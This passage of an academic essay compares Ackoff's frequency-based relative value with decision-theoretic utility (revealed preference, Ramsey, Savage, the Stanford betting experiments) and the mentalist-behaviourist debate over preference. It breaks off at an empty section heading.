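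Ackoff builds a purposeful system from two goal-seeking machines. In one environment, machine A pursues goal 1 and machine B pursues goal 2. In another environment, they swap goals. A controller uses random numbers to switch on either A or B. The whole system can now pursue either goal in either environment, so it is purposeful by Ackoff's definition. He also wrote that a purposeful system "displays will", but few people would attribute will to a machine whose goals are selected by random numbers.

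Ackoff chose the machine example deliberately, to show that parts which are not purposeful can make up a whole that is. If purpose is a pattern in behaviour, then a system that changes its goals at random differs from one that changes them for good reasons only if their patterns of behaviour differ. Anyone who thinks values explain choices will probably take the machine as a refutation of the definition.

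Ackoff's definitions also apply to groups. An *organisation* is a purposeful system with at least two purposeful parts that share a purpose and divide the work between them. Two people with a stalled car are an organisation if one pushes while the other tries to start it. An organism is different because its organs have no will of their own.

The values of a group can differ from those of its members. Suppose three friends each independently choose Italian food over Chinese with a probability of 0.6, and go wherever the majority wants. All three choose Italian with a probability of 0.216, and exactly two with a probability of 0.432, so the group chooses Italian with a probability of 0.648. The group therefore values Italian more highly than any of the friends does. The opposite can also happen. In Ackoff's example, the members of a committee all have purposes but never agree on anything,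 so the committee does nothing.

### The conditions for a purposeful state

In 1962 Ackoff had started from the situation and not from the kind of system. He wrote P_i for the probability that an individual selects course of action C_i, and V_j for the relative value of outcome O_j to that individual in that environment. E_ij is the efficiency of C_i for O_j, as before. An individual is in a *purposeful state* if

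- P_1 > 0 and P_2 > 0 for at least two courses of action, C_1 and C_2;
- V_j > 0 for at least one outcome;
- E_1j > 0, E_2j > 0 and E_1j ≠ E_2j for at least one outcome that has a value above zero.

In Ackoff's plain-English version, an individual in a purposeful state wants something and has alternative ways to pursue it that work to some extent, but not equally well. The woman who likes rye bread is in such a state because she uses both shops and the far one has rye more often. If both had rye equally often, her choice of shop would not affect her chances of getting it, so she would not be in a purposeful state with respect to rye.

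The condition on efficiency excludes too much. If the near shop stops selling rye, its efficiency for rye falls to zero and the woman no longer meets the condition, even though her choice of shop now affects her chance of getting rye more than before. Ackoff explained the condition as requiring that the choice can "make a difference", which it does here. He may instead have thought, reasonably, that a course of action which cannot produce an outcome is not a means to it.

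Ackoff had already used the purposeful state in *Towards a Behavioral Theory of Communication* (1958) to classify the effects of a message by what it changes in the person who receives it. A message informs her if it changes the probabilities of her choices, instructs her if it changes the efficiencies of her courses of action, and motivates her if it changes the values of her objectives. The amount of information, instruction or motivation in a message is the amount in her purposeful state after she receives it minus the amount before.

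These effects are hard for an observer to tell apart. Suppose a neighbour's note leads the woman to bake her own rye bread more often. The note may contain a better recipe, which makes baking more likely to succeed (instruction), or it may praise home-made rye, which makes her want it more (motivation). An observer who only counts how often she bakes cannot tell which happened. He needs a measure of value that stays the same when efficiencies change.

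### Why the outcomes have to be certain

Ackoff's solution was to define relative value by what a system would do if each outcome in the set were available with certainty. The example of a goat in a pen with two gates shows why this helps. Behind each gate the goat finds either food or water, never both. Gate 1 leads to food with probability 0.6 and water with probability 0.4. Gate 2 leads to food with probability 0.2 and water with probability 0.8. The goat takes gate 1 nine times in ten.

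The calculation that gave the shopper's chance of rye bread is, in symbols,

P(O_j) = Σ_i P_i E_ij,

and it gives the goat food with a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56 and water with a probability of 0.44. These figures mix the goat's choices with the keeper's arrangements.

Suppose the keeper rearranges the pen so that gate 1 always leads to food and gate 2 always leads to water. The efficiency of gate 1 for food is 1 and that of gate 2 is 0, so the sum reduces to P_1, and the probability that the goat gets food is the probability that it takes gate 1. Choosing a means is now the same as choosing an outcome. If the goat takes the food gate seven times in ten under these conditions, food has a relative value of 0.7 to it and water 0.3.

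Making the outcome of each choice certain removes luck from the result. But the goat must also know where the gates lead, and a muddy path to the water might put it off for reasons unrelated to thirst.

The values depend on the set of outcomes. They add up to 1, so if the keeper opens a third gate that leads to shade and the goat sometimes takes it, at least one of the values for food and water must fall. The definition doesn't determine whether the ratio between those two values would stay at seven to three. If the goat could eat and drink on the same visit, "both" would need a value of its own.

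### Goals, objectives and ideals

Ackoff calls the outcome with the highest relative value the *preferred* outcome. He defines a *goal* as a preferred outcome that the system can obtain within a specified period. An *objective* is a preferred outcome that it cannot obtain within that period but can obtain later. An *ideal* is an objective that it can never obtain but can approach without limit. For a first-year pupil at an American high school, getting into the second year is a goal and graduating is an objective. For science, error-free observation is an ideal.

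The definition of a goal has an odd consequence for systems that vary their choices. The goat prefers food, so food is by definition its goal, even on the three occasions in ten when it walks to the water and nothing about its behaviour suggests this. Ackoff could reply that the goat is thirstier on those occasions, but then the conditions are not constant, and the goat is not showing the freedom to change its ends that makes it purposeful. It would be more natural to say that its goal is usually food and sometimes water.

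Ideals cause a different problem, because relative value depends on what a system would do if it could have each outcome with certainty, and nobody can ever have an ideal. An observer cannot offer a scientist error-free measurements, but he could offer her a choice between instruments with errors of 2 per cent and 1 per cent, then 1 per cent and half a per cent, and so on. If she always chose the more accurate one, he could reasonably infer that she is working towards zero error. But she might instead be satisfied with an error slightly smaller than that of the best instrument he can offer, so no choice he could arrange would establish that she is pursuing an ideal.

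### What a situation is worth

With relative values in hand, Ackoff could calculate the *expected value* of a purposeful state. The formula is

EV = Σ_i Σ_j P_i E_ij V_j.

When the goat goes back to the pen with uncertain gates, gate 1 is worth 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 to it. Gate 2 is worth 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. Since it takes gate 1 nine times in ten, its state is worth 0.9 × 0.54 + 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.524. The goat could raise this value to 0.54 by always taking gate 1.

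It is not clear why the goat doesn't maximise expected value. The same puzzle arises in the pen where both outcomes are certain. By the goat's own values, taking food every time would have been worth 0.7. Taking food seven times in ten and water three times is worth only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Yet if the goat had always taken food, food would have had a value of 1 and water a value of 0. Apart from ties, a system that always maximised expected value could never have a relative value between 0 and 1. Ackoff's definitions don't require a system to maximise anything, so this is not a contradiction. But it is hard to say what the goat would gain by maximising, unless the probabilities of its choices also measure how strongly it wants each thing.

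Ackoff used expected value to measure relations between individuals. The degree to which one individual cooperates with another is the expected value of the other's state when the first is present, minus its expected value when the first is absent. Suppose a second goat butts the feeder, which raises the chance of food behind gate 1 from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers the chance of water to 0.2. Gate 1 now has an expected value of 0.62 to the first goat. If the first goat still chooses that gate nine times in ten, the expected value of its state rises from 0.524 to 0.596, so the second goat's degree of cooperation is 0.072. A negative figure would mean conflict. If two parties gain unequally from each other, Ackoff says one exploits the other, and if both gain, he calls the exploitation benevolent.

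Ackoff defined competition as conflict under rules that serve some further end. Two tennis players are in conflict over who wins, but the conflict gives both the recreation they came for. An observer who assumed that winning was their only goal would find it hard to explain why they don't look for weaker opponents.

### Carrying values from one environment to another

The keeper measured the goat's values in a pen where outcomes were certain, then used them to calculate the worth of a pen where outcomes were uncertain. Ackoff defines V_j as the value of an outcome to an individual *in a given environment*, and the two pens are different environments. The calculation therefore works only if the goat's values are the same in both, which the definitions do not guarantee.

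The machine with the random-number controller shows how far the values can shift. Suppose the controller switches on machine A with probability 0.7 in both environments, and each machine always reaches its goal. Goal 1 then has a relative value of 0.7 in the first environment, where A pursues it, and 0.3 in the second, where B does. Anyone who measured the system's values in one environment and applied them in the other would get its preference backwards.

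Animals are probably more stable than this, but a goat that prefers food on a cool morning may prefer water on a hot afternoon. The keeper can check for such changes by offering guaranteed outcomes on days with different weather and relying only on values that stay the same. Checking whether those values also hold when outcomes are uncertain is harder. He would need a rule that predicts how often a goat with given values will then choose each gate, and Ackoff's definitions don't include one.

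Even the original measurement takes some care, because the keeper can estimate a probability only by repeating the choice, and each choice changes the goat's needs. If he lets it choose ten times in an hour, it may alternate between food and water merely because it has just eaten or drunk. He could allow one choice a day, after the same feeding routine, but the goat would still get older and the seasons would still change, so "constant conditions" can only be approximate.

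The measure of cooperation has the same weakness. Adding a second goat to the pen changes the first goat's environment and may change its values. If goats eat more eagerly in company, part of any rise in the first goat's expected value will come from its greater appetite rather than from the second goat's help. To separate the two effects, the keeper would have to repeat the test with guaranteed outcomes while both goats were present.

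### The perfectly consistent chooser

Suppose the baker offers the woman rye bread and white bread every day for a year, always under the same conditions, and she always takes the rye. In Ackoff's terms, it is uncertain whether she has a preference, though in ordinary speech she clearly prefers rye. Only purposeful systems have relative values, and a purposeful system "can produce different outcomes" in the same state, which she has never done when choosing bread.

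"Can" may mean that each outcome must have a probability above zero. On this reading the woman is not purposeful, at least about bread, so rye has no relative value to her. Some of what Ackoff wrote supports this reading. His 1962 conditions require at least two courses of action with probabilities above zero, and his random controller has to switch on each machine with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. But it would be peculiar if a woman who took white bread once in a thousand days valued rye at 0.999, while a woman who never took it had no values to measure and was in the same class as the electronic rat.

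The other reading, which is probably what Ackoff meant, is that "can" refers to an ability the system need not use. In 1962 he explained the condition on probabilities as having "at least two potential courses of action", and in 1971 he let relative value range up to 1, which would be pointless if a value of 1 disqualified the system from having values. On this reading, rye has a value of 1 to the woman and white bread has a value of 0.

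But an observer now has to detect an ability that she never exercises. He could pay her to take the white bread, and she might agree, but he would have changed the conditions. Her agreement would not establish that she can choose, because the computer that plays two games also changes its goal when conditions change, and Ackoff denies that it chooses between the games. The observer could look at similar people who do sometimes take white bread, as Singer would have advised, but she may differ from them in just this respect. He could also study her brain, but then he would no longer be defining value by behaviour alone.

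Ackoff has to require that the system be purposeful. Otherwise, a heating system that always brought the room to 20 degrees would count as valuing that temperature at 1, and there would be no difference between keeping a state and valuing it.

The best repair is probably to apply the requirement to the whole system rather than to each choice. If the woman sometimes has tea and sometimes coffee under the same conditions, she has shown that she can choose between ends, and the observer may then assign her a value of 1 for rye. This fits Ackoff's wording, since he defined purposeful *systems*, and it needs no evidence beyond behaviour. But rye now has value to her only if she is inconsistent about something else, and somebody with completely settled habits would still have no values.

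Ackoff departed somewhat from Singer. Singer found a person's will in what stays the same when circumstances vary, and thought that a man who could be talked out of dinner into something unrelated had a weak will. Ackoff kept the idea that a system can reach one end by several means, but added that it must be able to change its ends while its circumstances stay the same. A woman who always takes rye, whatever the weather and whoever is serving, shows the constancy Singer looked for, but her behaviour doesn't show the ability to change ends that Ackoff required.

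### Asking people to compare outcomes

Ackoff had earlier worked on a method that works better for people who choose consistently. In *An Approximate Measure of Value*, Churchman and Ackoff (1954) wanted to help decision-makers with several objectives find the best course of action. They multiplied a course's efficiency for each outcome by the outcome's importance, and recommended the course with the highest expected total. This is close to the later formula for expected value, except that Churchman and Ackoff estimated the weights from the choices that decision-makers make or say they would make.

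For example, a manager might rank prompt delivery above low cost, and low cost above few defects. She provisionally gives them weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.3. An analyst then asks whether she would rather have prompt delivery alone or low cost and few defects together. Her weights imply that she would take prompt delivery, since 0.6 + 0.3 is less than 1. If she prefers the other two, she has to revise the weights, perhaps to 1, 0.7 and 0.4. Dividing these by their total of 2.1 gives about 0.48, 0.33 and 0.19.

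The manager may be so consistent that she would choose prompt delivery every time if she could have only one of the three outcomes. Prompt delivery would then have a relative value of 1 under the 1971 definition, and the other two would have 0. But she can still say that low cost matters more to her than few defects, and comparing one outcome with the other two gives the analyst some idea of how much that outcome matters.

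The method assumes that the value of two outcomes together is the sum of their separate values. This can easily fail. For example, a left shoe and a right shoe are worth much more as a pair than the sum of their separate values. Ackoff dealt with a similar problem in 1962 by treating such combinations as single outcomes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three objectives have eight combinations, including none of them, and ten have 1,024.

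The more serious drawback is that the analyst now relies on what people say. Singer might not have objected, since a verbal answer is a kind of behaviour, but the answer is useful only if the manager understands the question, can imagine the outcomes and answers honestly. Animals cannot answer such questions at all. The method therefore loses much of what attracted systems theorists to a behavioural definition, which was that it would apply to animals, machines and firms in the same way.

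Some evidence suggests that the exact form of the question matters little. *Weighting Multiple Criteria* compares six ways of collecting experts' judgements (ranking, rating, three kinds of paired comparison, and the successive comparisons that Churchman and Ackoff had developed). The judges weighed six criteria in each of three situations: the design of a specific air defence system, the design of a general one, and the choice of a manager for part of a development programme. The six methods produced weights that did not differ significantly, though the experiment may have been too small to detect differences. Since simple ranking gave similar weights to the other methods, asking the judges how much more one criterion mattered than another may have added little. Agreement between the methods also doesn't show that the judges would choose as they said.

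## Value as a measure of preference: decision theory

Ackoff has trouble with a woman who buys rye bread every day of the year, because her choices never vary. She is an easy case for decision theorists, who start from a ranking of options and look for numbers that fit it, because her purchases clearly show that she ranks rye above white. They have more trouble finding out how much she prefers rye, since a ranking gives only the order of the options.

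### From choices to a ranking

Samuelson's approach infers the ranking from choices. If a customer takes rye when she could have had white, she reveals that she prefers rye. The inference works only if her later choices don't contradict it. The *weak axiom of revealed preference* rules out the simplest contradictions. If a customer always picks exactly one option, the axiom requires that, having picked rye when white was available, she never picks white when rye is available.

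Suppose a baker records what two customers, Anna and Ben, pick from every possible selection of three loaves.

| Loaves on offer | Anna picks | Ben picks |
|---|---|---|
| Rye and white | Rye | White |
| Rye and sourdough | Rye | Rye |
| White and sourdough | Sourdough | Sourdough |
| All three | Rye | Rye |

Anna satisfies the axiom, and her choices fit the ranking rye, sourdough, white. Ben violates it because he picks rye when all three loaves are available but white when he can have only rye or white, so no ranking fits his choices. Rubinstein and Salant (2008) explain in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* that a person who picks one option from every possible set satisfies the axiom if and only if she always picks the highest-ranked option available in some fixed ranking.

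Ben may still have a sensible method. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first rules out any hotel that has fewer stars and costs more than another, then chooses among the rest by a more complicated rule. Ben might likewise rule out white bread when there is sourdough, because the sourdough is fresher and cheaper, and otherwise prefer white to rye and rye to sourdough. An observer who guessed this method could work out both parts from the table, but would not have found a single ranking.

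Economists usually have records of purchases at different prices, which are harder to interpret. A shopper who buys one basket when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the one she bought. With three or more goods, her preferences can satisfy the weak axiom and still form a cycle, in which she prefers basket X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The *generalised axiom* rules out cycles of any length, and Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a shopper's purchases satisfy it exactly when some well-behaved utility function fits them.

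Passing this test may mean very little. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) calculated what share of all the ways to spend two budgets would pass. In their example the share was about 82 per cent with two goods and about 95 per cent with three. They proved that the share approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided the number of shopping trips is fixed and prices vary enough. So an economist who finds that a supermarket customer's receipts pass the test has learnt almost nothing about whether the customer has a stable ranking.

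### From a ranking to a scale

The baker can find out where sourdough lies between Anna's other two loaves by offering her a gamble. She can have sourdough for certain, or he will toss a coin and give her rye if it lands heads and white if it lands tails. If she doesn't mind which offer she takes, and she thinks heads and tails equally likely, then

u(sourdough) = ½ u(rye) + ½ u(white).

If we give rye a utility of 10 and white a utility of 0, sourdough has a utility of 5. If she prefers the sourdough, its utility is above 5, and the baker can raise the chance of rye until she is indifferent. If that happens at 0.8, sourdough has a utility of 8.

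The 10 and the 0 are arbitrary. With 50 for rye and 30 for white, the coin toss would give sourdough a utility of 40, which is still halfway. In general, we can replace u by au + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, and represent the same preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives Celsius and Fahrenheit as examples of scales like this. We can meaningfully say that the gap between rye and sourdough is as large as the gap between sourdough and white, but not that Anna values rye twice as much as sourdough, just as 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10.

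In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which this kind of measurement works. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, recounts how the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage then proposed a way to test it. Suppose a man is indifferent between $600 for certain and a gamble that pays $1,000 with probability 0.6 and $500 otherwise. If $500 has a utility of 0 and $1,000 a utility of 1, then $600 has a utility of 0.6. Suppose he is also indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a gamble that pays $10,000 with probability 0.2 and $500 otherwise. Then $10,000 has a utility of 5. We can use these utilities to predict a choice he hasn't yet made. He should be indifferent between $600 for certain and a gamble that pays $10,000 with probability 0.12 and $500 otherwise, because 0.12 × 5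 = 0.6. If he isn't, he does not maximise expected utility.

All this assumes we know what the person believes. If Anna thinks the coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads, her indifference means sourdough has a utility of 6 for her, and the baker who wrote down 5 is wrong. An observer who knows neither her utilities nor her beliefs can't work out either from her indifference, because it gives only one equation with two unknowns.

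### Ramsey's method

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had already solved this problem in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He measured belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it, rather than by a feeling of conviction, because people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted (Suppes 2006, *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*). The traditional way to measure this is to find the lowest odds at which the person will bet. But her hundredth pound may matter less to her than her first, so the odds depend on what money is worth to her as well as on what she believes.

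Ramsey begins by looking for an *ethically neutral* proposition p, one whose truth or falsity does not in itself matter to the person. The observer offers Anna two bets. One gives her rye if p is true and white if it is false, and the other does the reverse. If she prefers rye to white but is indifferent between the bets, she must believe p to degree one half, because otherwise she would prefer the bet that gives her rye in the more likely case.

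The proposition has to be neutral because the prizes could otherwise be worth more when it is true. Suppose p is "my sister will visit tonight", and Anna's sister loves rye. Anna then has more to gain from rye if the visit happens, so if she is indifferent between the two bets, she must think the visit less likely than not. Ramsey gave no sustained argument that neutral propositions exist and simply made it his first axiom. (Edward Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, has since proved a similar theorem that does not need them.)

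The observer can now use p to compare differences in value. Suppose Anna is indifferent between a bet that gives her rye if p is true and a stale roll if it is false, and a bet that gives her sourdough if p is true and white if it is false. Every prize has a chance of one half in her eyes, so

½ u(rye) + ½ u(roll) = ½ u(sourdough) + ½ u(white),

and therefore

u(rye) − u(sourdough) = u(white) − u(roll).

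The step from sourdough up to rye is as large as the step from the roll up to white. If rye, sourdough and white have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the roll has a utility of −5. By finding more equal steps, the observer can build a utility scale without assuming anything about Anna's beliefs except that she believes p to degree one half.

Finally, he uses the scale to measure her other beliefs. Suppose a currant bun has a utility of 5.5. Anna is indifferent between the bun for certain and a bet that gives her rye if the next customer is left-handed and sourdough if not. Her degree of belief that the next customer is left-handed is

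(5.5 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.1.

The answer has to be the same whatever prizes the observer uses. If it were 0.1 with bread and 0.3 with cake, Anna would have no single degree of belief for him to measure.

Suppes admired this method but thought it incomplete. He compared belief with electricity in the nineteenth century, when physicists could measure a current's effects without knowing what a current was. An observer who follows Ramsey can tell how strongly Anna believes something from what she would choose, but not how she came to believe it or what her belief consists in.

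### Savage's theorem

Savage extended Ramsey's idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He treated an *act* as a list of what a person gets in each possible state of the world. If she takes an umbrella, for instance, she stays dry but has to carry it when it rains, and has to carry it for nothing when it doesn't. Savage assumed that she can rank all such acts and that her ranking never goes round in a circle. He also made the following assumptions.

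- If two acts have the same result in some states, what that shared result is makes no difference to how she ranks them.
- She ranks the results themselves in the same way in every state that she thinks possible.
- If she would rather bet on one event than on another, she would do so whatever the prize.
- She is not indifferent between everything, and she can divide the world into events so improbable that changing an act's result in any one of them would not reverse a strict preference.

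(A more technical condition deals with acts that have infinitely many possible results.) Savage proved that there is then exactly one set of probabilities P, and a utility function u, such that she ranks act f at least as high as act g if and only if

Σ_k P(E_k) u(f_k) ≥ Σ_k P(E_k) u(g_k).

Here exactly one of the events E_k will occur, and f_k and g_k are what the two acts give her if E_k occurs. Her utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale. Her probabilities are unique only if each result has the same utility in every state.

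These assumptions are demanding. Anna has to rank every possible assignment of results to states, including an act that gives her a dry picnic in a thunderstorm. The division into ever less probable events also requires infinitely many states, which no experimenter can offer. Davidson and Suppes (1956) therefore built a theory for finitely many options in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, to bring it closer to what people face in an experiment.

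Mathematicians call a result like Savage's a *representation theorem*. It shows that anybody whose preferences meet the conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. It doesn't show that she has the utilities in her head or multiplies them by probabilities. We could reverse the sign of every utility and describe her just as accurately as minimising expected disutility. Rye's higher expected utility also doesn't explain why Anna prefers it to the coin toss, since we gave it the higher number because she prefers it. The numbers are still useful for predicting what she will do when the baker offers her a new bet.

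### An experiment with nonsense dice

In spring 1954, the philosophers Davidson and Suppes and the psychologist Siegel tried Ramsey's method on students at Stanford University. They described the experiment in full in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955) and published it as a book, *Decision Making*, in 1957. Their subjects were 19 male students who had signed up with the university's employment service for dull work, such as stapling, at a dollar an hour. When each student arrived, the experimenters offered him the chance to gamble with two hours' pay instead. Only one student they approached refused.

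The experimenters needed an event that every student considered exactly as likely as not. A coin didn't work because most students preferred to bet on one side, and odd and even numbers on a die had the same problem. The experimenters therefore had dice made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. All 19 students treated the two syllables as equally likely, to within a cent. The experimenters rotated three such dice, each with its own syllables, because students who saw the same syllable several times in a row began to expect the other.

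They then gave a loss of 4 cents a utility of −1 and a gain of 6 cents a utility of 1. Next they looked for a larger loss, c, that made the student indifferent between losing 4 cents for certain and an even chance of winning 6 cents or losing c. This is the baker's question to Anna with the middle and top values known and the bottom one unknown. Since −1 is halfway between 1 and −3, the loss c has a utility of −3. From there they found the amounts with utilities of 3, −5 and 5.

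A student had to choose one of the two bets and nearly always made the same choice when shown the same pair again, so the experimenters could not observe indifference directly. They changed one amount a cent at a time and noted where he switched, which gave them a range for each amount. For one student, the loss with a utility of −3 was between 10 and 11 cents, the gain with a utility of 3 was between 11 and 12 cents, and the gain with a utility of 5 was between 14 and 18 cents. If he had cared only about his average winnings, these amounts would have been 14, 16 and 26 cents.

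Davidson and colleagues checked these values with further bets. In one, the same student chose between an even chance of winning 6 or 11 cents and an even chance of losing 4 cents or winning x cents. His utilities implied that he should switch to the riskier bet when x was between 14 and 18 cents, and he did. Someone who wanted the highest average winnings would have switched only when x was more than 21 cents.

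Fifteen of the 19 students passed all the experimenters' checks, and for 12 of those 15, utility was not proportional to money. Of the four who failed, two had been reluctant to gamble with their pay. The other two were tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically.

Seven of the successful students then bet on one side of a four-sided die, which had a real chance of one quarter. For five of them, three different sets of prizes gave compatible degrees of belief, which were below one quarter for four of the five. One student's degree of belief was between 0.17 and 0.18. When the experimenters measured eight students' utilities again, between a few days and several weeks later, three students reproduced their earlier results exactly, and only one gave very different results.

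This is good evidence that some people's choices among small bets fit a single scale, but the test was more lenient than the result of 15 out of 19 suggests. The amount c came from comparing a gamble with a certain loss, so a student's enjoyment of gambling would distort it. For a third of the students, the experimenters had to adjust c before the later values would fit. The uncertainty also grew with each step, and for one student the gain with a utility of 5 could have been anything from 10 to 23 cents. It is hard for a student to contradict so wide a range. Davidson and colleagues compared his choices with those of someone who maximises average winnings, but they did not work out how often careless choices would have passed.

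Money also makes consistency easy, because everyone prefers more of it. In *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model* (1956), Davidson and Suppes offered seven music students bets with classical records as prizes instead of money. According to Moscati, so many of the students' preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) that it was difficult even to rank the records. The students probably found the records too similar. By 1961 Suppes thought the experimental results were too fragile to support the large claims made for utility theory.

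### How the two kinds of value differ

Ramsey and Savage derive value from a ranking, whereas Ackoff derives it from frequencies. On Savage's theory, a goat that takes food seven times in ten and water three times must be indifferent or must keep changing its mind, because the theory has no concept of preferring food seven times in ten. This is a weakness. Davidson and Marschak (1958) point out in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* that people do not always repeat their choices, even when nothing relevant seems to have changed, and that the best-known theories of decision neglect this.

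Decision theorists can use frequencies without adopting Ackoff's measure. In an earlier experiment at Harvard, the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee offered people bets on poker dice, and people often changed their answers when a bet was repeated. Mosteller and Nogee counted a person as indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time. They used frequency only to find this point, and calculated utilities from the odds and the prizes. If a person accepted a bet 70 per cent of the time, they took him to prefer it to refusing, but did not treat the 70 per cent as an amount of value.

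Anna's choices show how much the two measures can differ. She always takes rye when all three loaves are on offer, so rye has a relative value of 1 and the others have 0. These values would be the same whether she found sourdough nearly as good as rye or hardly better than white. The coin toss distinguishes these cases, because sourdough might have a utility of 9 in the first and 1 in the second.

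That extra information comes from gambles, which Ackoff deliberately excluded. Ramsey and Savage needed them because their only evidence of how much more a person values one option than another is the risk she will take to get the better one. But her willingness to take risks may have other causes. Suppose a man is indifferent between £40 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing. The utility of £40 is then halfway between the utilities of nothing and £100. Perhaps the first £40 matters as much to him as the next £60, or perhaps he dislikes gambling. Either would explain his indifference. Ackoff's measurement avoids this ambiguity.

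Decision theorists have a rule that Ackoff lacked for working out the value of uncertain outcomes from the values of certain ones. Under this rule, a goat that prefers food to water should always take the gate with the better chance of food. If it takes that gate only nine times in ten, it breaks the rule, and a decision theorist would have to say that it makes mistakes, that its preferences change or that it misjudges the odds.

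The two approaches also differ on who has values. Savage's theorem gives utilities only to people whose choices are consistent, so Ben has no utility function for the three loaves. Davidson and colleagues said that when students failed their checks, the fault lay in the whole pattern of choices, not in any single answer. Ackoff does not require this consistency. Ben's choices give white a relative value of 1 when the only alternative is rye and 0 when sourdough is also available. These values do not contradict each other, because relative value always belongs to a particular set of outcomes.

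A heating system that always turns on below 20 degrees is as consistent as Anna. Ackoff excludes it because it cannot choose its ends, but it meets the weak axiom if we describe "on" and "off" as its options. Rubinstein and Salant observe that if economists treated a person as a robot that receives a set of options and produces one of them, her consistency would describe her procedure and have no mental meaning. A decision theorist who thinks Anna has preferences and the heating system doesn't must therefore rely on something besides the consistency of their choices.

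## Are preferences patterns of choice or states of mind?

Mentalists say that preferences are states of mind that cause choices, so Anna has them and an equally consistent heating system doesn't. Behaviourists in economics answer that "Anna prefers rye" only describes what she picks or would pick, though they usually mean this as a claim about "preference" as a technical term. Beck (2024) points out in *The specter of revealed preference theory* that such an economist can still sincerely tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and be referring to a state of mind.

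### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as her objectives, values or norms. His example is a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing. She thinks it rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Let x stand for nothing, y for one apple and z for the other, and let C give what she picks from each set. Then

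C({x, y}) = x and C({x, y, z}) = y.

The guest chooses x over y when they are the only options, but chooses y when z is also available, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. Ben did the same when he chose white bread over rye, but chose rye when sourdough was also available. The guest's choices make sense once we know her rule, while Ben's might come from a rule or from confusion.

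Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, showed how the standard theory can account for the guest's choices. They list the options that a norm forbids in each situation and require only that she choose the best of the rest. With one apple in the basket, the norm forbids taking it, so her choice of no apple reveals nothing about how she ranks the two options. With two apples, the norm forbids nothing, so her choice of an apple reveals that she likes it at least as much as no apple, and a single ranking fits both choices.

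The repair works, but it puts no limit on what may count as a norm. An observer who could invent norms freely could make any choices fit by claiming that a norm forbade every option the guest didn't take. He therefore needs separate evidence that the norm exists, as Sen said. He could get it without knowing the guest's state of mind, by watching what happens at other dinners when somebody takes the last apple.

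Sen had earlier argued against reading too much into choices. His 1977 essay "Rational Fools" distinguishes *sympathy* from *commitment*, in a passage quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012). If a woman feels sick when she learns that soldiers are torturing prisoners, her concern is sympathy. If the news makes her no worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, her concern is commitment. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) lists narrow self-interest as Sen's third motive, in which a person cares only about the goods she enjoys.

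Commitment is a serious problem for anyone who uses a person's choices to infer what is good for her. It is much less of a problem for a behaviourist, who can say that the woman prefers to stop the torture without saying that she gains by it. The mentalist Daniel Hausman, in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024), also denies that preferring something means expecting to benefit from it. His example is Abigail, who wants the Republicans to win back the US Senate although she correctly believes that the result won't affect her interests. He thinks preferences in economics have to include moral commitments, because otherwise they would not determine choices.

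### Romeo's mistake

Hausman's main objection to the behaviourists is that preferences affect choices only by way of beliefs. In his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, he used the case of Romeo, who finds Juliet in a drugged sleep, thinks she is dead and kills himself. Someone who equates preference with choice, and knows that Juliet would have woken, has to conclude that Romeo preferred death to a life with her.

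The diner who wrongly thinks his favourite pizzeria is closed makes the same kind of mistake as Romeo, but an observer can tell the diner that it is open and see where he goes next week. Romeo's mistake kills him, so his preference can't be tested this way. If he preferred life with Juliet to death, as audiences believe, he had that preference even though he never made a choice that showed it.

Hausman takes a preference to be a *total subjective comparative evaluation*. It is comparative because it ranks one option against another, and subjective because it ranks options as the person understands them. It is total because it includes everything that influences the person's choice apart from beliefs and constraints. If Jill ranks options only by how much she would enjoy them, or only by how much they would benefit her uncle, her ranking is partial. A total ranking need not be careful, and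 parts of it may rest on a whim.

He also argues that economists need to consider people's preferences between things they don't get to choose between. A voter cannot choose who wins an election, but we explain her vote by who she wants to win. Or suppose Anna moves first in a game, and if she goes left, Ben will choose between outcomes a and b. Anna has to know how she ranks a and b to decide whether to go left, even though she will never choose between them.

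A behaviourist can reply that Anna's ranking is what she *would* choose if the decision were hers. Hausman answers that a hypothetical choice is only a prediction, and that a disposition to choose something if one believed it was available is already a mental preference. The second point is too strong. Hausman accepts Guala's argument that committees, animals and robots can have such dispositions, with different causes from ours, so he limits his account to human beings. That limit is a serious drawback for a systems theorist who wants one definition for a rat, a person and a firm.

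The philosopher Erik Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), doubts that economists need an explicit definition of preference. He also objects that nobody does the reasoning needed to rank everything completely. Hausman agrees, and says that complete rankings are an idealisation that works tolerably well when there are few options, as when someone chooses between cars on a shortlist.

### An argument from scientific practice

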